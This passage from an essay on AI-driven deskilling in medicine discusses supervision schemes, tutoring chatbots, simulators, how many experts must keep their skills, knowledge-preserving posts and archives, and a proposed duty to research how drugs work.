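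This blocks the first step, because the doctor now delegates only the checking of the reasoning. The evidence for it is indirect but stronger than the evidence for AI-free days. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seemed to learn from their own errors, and people in the study of skin diagnosis relied more on AI when they saw its explanation first. It also requires less vigilance than the usual arrangement, in which a doctor looks over whatever the system produces. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, quoted by Becker's Health IT (2026), said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that hospitals cannot go on relying on that vigilance for safety. A doctor who has already committed to an answer can see that the AI system's answer is different without having to stay vigilant.

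The cost is time, a few minutes for each patient, and a tired doctor will be tempted to skip it.

### The supervision scheme of Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin

In their 2025 review, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed a conversation for supervisors to have with a trainee who has used AI. They call it DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. If the student with the breathless patient took her list of possible causes from a chatbot, the conversation might go like this.

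1. The supervisor finds out how the student reached her answer, including what she thought herself, what she asked the chatbot and what she did with the reply.
2. She asks for the evidence: which of the patient's symptoms point to a clot, which do not, and why anyone should trust this chatbot on such a question.
3. The student describes where she reasoned well and where she took something on trust, and the supervisor gives her own view.
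4. The supervisor teaches a general point, such as how to look for a single cause of two symptoms.
5. She recommends how the student should use AI next time.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review that contrasts two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work, for instance by making the diagnosis herself and having AI summarise the research on treatment. A "cyborg" works with AI at every stage. The review also recommends that trainees stop at "leaps of faith", the moments when they can't retrace how the AI got its answer, and deliberately evaluate that answer before going on.

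The scheme is meant to prevent never-skilling, and its second step gives the student practice at checking. It takes up supervisors' time, which hospitals are short of. Oettl and colleagues point out that the supervisor may also know less about AI than the student does. The review recommends the scheme but does not report a trial of it.

### AI that teaches

Designers could build some of this into a chatbot by making it ask questions before giving answers. Wachter suggests AI tools that periodically test or coach their users.

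The best trial of this idea, by Bastani and colleagues, divided high-school mathematics students in Turkey into three groups. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a tutor version that withheld the answer and gave hints written with teachers' help, and the third without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but the tutor group's gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

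Oettl and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a doctor who has to confirm or reject each suggestion learns a little each time, and that deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only once AI does a whole task alone. They cite radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease with an AI tool, and whose scores agreed 22% better. But those residents were using the tool when they were assessed, so the result measures performance rather than learning, and Bastani's students show how much the two can differ.

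A tutor can hold back the answer in a practice case, but that is unacceptable when a real patient may have a clot in the lung. Greengrass has designed a system called BRACE for use with real patients. It would keep track of the diagnoses a doctor is considering and the questions she has not yet settled, and prompt her to check something when a case looks risky. It would never tell her that her reasoning was good enough, because that judgement is one of the skills he wants to protect. He warns that AI help can backfire. For example, an AI summary for the next shift may leave out the first doctor's doubts, so that her colleague mistakes her guess for a fact.

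Greengrass predicts that doctors who do more of the reasoning themselves while using BRACE will perform better in later tests without AI. Nobody has tested this yet. He also insists that records of doctors' reasoning not be used to assess them, since people who expect to be graded hide their uncertainty.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

If AI alone is more accurate than unaided doctors, then whenever doctors keep up their skills by treating patients without AI, some of those patients get worse care.

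Suppose again that doctors find growths in 5.6 more patients per hundred with AI, and in 6 fewer when it fails and they are out of practice. If regular unaided colonoscopies prevent that loss, they benefit patients overall only if doctors do them about as rarely as the AI fails. If it fails 2% of the time, that means roughly one colonoscopy in fifty, and it is doubtful that so little practice would preserve their skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of theirs unaided, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Practice also helps doctors catch AI errors on ordinary days, which this calculation leaves out. Where AI adds nothing, as with the experienced Norwegians, working without it does patients no harm.

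Patients already take on some risk for the sake of medical training when a resident operates, and they generally accept it because a senior surgeon is supervising. AI can provide a similar backup. During a colonoscopy, it could analyze the video without alerting the doctor while she searches, then show her anything she missed before she removes the scope. The patient benefits from both searches, and the doctor learns what she overlooked, which she would not on a day without AI. But she may search less carefully if she knows about the backup, and an emergency may not leave time for two attempts.

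Answering before seeing the AI's answer also carries a risk, because people grow attached to their answers. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80. In 17 cases only the AI is right, and in 2 only the doctor is. If she always accepts the AI's answer, 95 patients get the right diagnosis. If she keeps her own in half of those 19 disagreements, whether or not she is right, 87 or 88 do. To beat the AI alone, she would have to be more than 8.5 times as likely to keep her answer when she is right as when she is wrong. Her first answer is therefore more useful as practice, and as a reason to order another test when the two disagree, than as grounds for overruling the system.

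The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in the Annals of Internal Medicine that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They reason that AI cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept a risk and take responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This is a good reason for doctors to understand treatments well enough to answer for them, but it doesn't show that they should diagnose without AI when using it would give a better diagnosis.

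Wachter calls the present quality of care "immoral" and says that avoiding AI because it is frightening would also harm patients.

### Simulators and unaided examinations

Doctors can practise on simulations without giving any patient worse care. In a 2002 randomised trial by Seymour and colleagues, surgical residents who had trained on a simulator dissected the gallbladder from a real patient's liver 29% faster than residents who had not, and made far fewer errors. Endoscopists could practise spotting growths in recordings. Watching 200 half-minute clips, some with growths and some without, would take under two hours.

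A simulator can show whether a doctor still has the skill, but it is a poor test of whether she uses that skill at work, because people look harder when they know someone is testing them. If the Polish doctors had stopped paying attention but could still recognise a growth, they might have passed such a test easily. Hospitals would have to combine simulator tests with records of what doctors find on ordinary days.

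Examinations give doctors a reason to keep practising their skills. Wachter points out that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. The experience of contest programmers who had to qualify under supervision suggests that such tests can keep out people who let AI replace practice. A useful examination for doctors would include patients whose usual treatment has stopped working and ask candidates to come up with explanations themselves.

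The strictness of a test of unaided skill depends on what happens to doctors who fail it. If a hospital suspends a doctor who fails but treats patients well with AI, those patients may have no doctor. It would make more sense to require the test only of those who teach, cover emergencies or lead when systems go down.

### How many people must keep an ability

A handful of doctors who stay in practice could preserve a skill, but they might take too long to teach it to everyone else if the profession lost its AI. Ehsan and colleagues put the number of radiation oncologists in the United States at about 5,000. If most of them could no longer plan a treatment unaided, the profession would have to train replacements. The table shows how long it would take to get back to 5,000, assuming that training takes five years, each new expert starts teaching at once, and nobody retires.

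| Experts who kept the ability | Years if each trains one person at a time | Years if each trains three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 200 | 25 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 5 |

Fifty experts would be enough to preserve the skill but far too few to save the patients. These figures are too pessimistic if most doctors are only out of practice, because Greengrass expects people to relearn faster than they first learned. They are too optimistic if the experts also have to treat everyone while they teach.

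The experts also need to be spread out. If all fifty worked at two hospitals that bought the same AI system, one bad decision about training could eliminate the whole group.

### Paying people to look after knowledge

Some of these experts could hold permanent posts in which they work through hard cases without AI, compare AI advice with what happened to patients, correct guidelines and train successors. These posts would aim to counter the third step, the thinning of general knowledge. They would also fund the work Robbins says senior experts do in maintaining knowledge for its own sake.

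Two hundred posts at $400,000 a year would cost $80 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $5 trillion Americans spend on health care each year. It would be harder to keep funding the posts when nothing seems wrong. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical trials, is about the closest thing medicine has to an institution of this kind, and in 2023 a British government funder stopped supporting its UK review groups.

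People who have to rebuild an ability also need records. The Finnish accountants recovered partly because they could compare their work with the old program's. An open archive for medicine would hold the data behind each AI finding, the version of the system that produced it and the attempts that failed. It would help with the fourth step, because people need to see this material to check or replace the AI's work. Companies would object to giving away methods, and hospitals would have to protect patients' privacy. Carter names preprint servers, where scientists post papers before review, and UniProt, a public database of proteins, as partial precedents, but thinks nothing yet exists on the scale AI science will need.

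An archive also needs people who can understand it. Carter proposes systems that would explain AI findings and help researchers decide which ones to study. He also wants tools that track where AI scientists' concepts diverge from human ones. He does not want to slow research down, but explaining findings uses money and computing power that could go to discovery, and he thinks AI scientists will probably do better without people involved. Four grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, which is modest evidence that experts can use such help.

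### A duty to study how a drug works

Governments could also require companies to look for a drug's mechanism after it goes on sale. American law requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective. The label must summarise what researchers have established about the mechanism or say that it is unknown. After approval, the Food and Drug Administration can order studies of a suspected serious risk, and if it approved the drug early on indirect evidence, it can require a trial to confirm the benefit. European regulators can also demand further studies of safety and effectiveness. A company may learn something about the mechanism while investigating a side effect, but neither system imposes a general duty to find it.

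A new duty to research how unexplained drugs work would keep biologists studying them without making patients wait for treatment. The duty could only require an attempt, since decades of research have not settled how metformin works. One version would require the maker of an unexplained drug to spend 1% of the drug's sales on independent research, or $10 million a year for a drug with annual sales of $1 billion.

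Companies might respond by claiming to know more than they do. If a plausible theory were enough to end the payments, companies would soon produce one for every drug, and a wrong theory can be worse than none, as the Admiralty found with limes. Regulators would have to ask for predictions that other laboratories had confirmed. Enforcement is already a problem under the present rules. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 early approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

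The duty would also not cover the invented lung treatment. Both drugs are old, so many manufacturers could sell them cheaply, and none would earn enough from the combination to fund years of biological research. Public funders would have to pay for it, or regulators would have to spread the cost across the industry.
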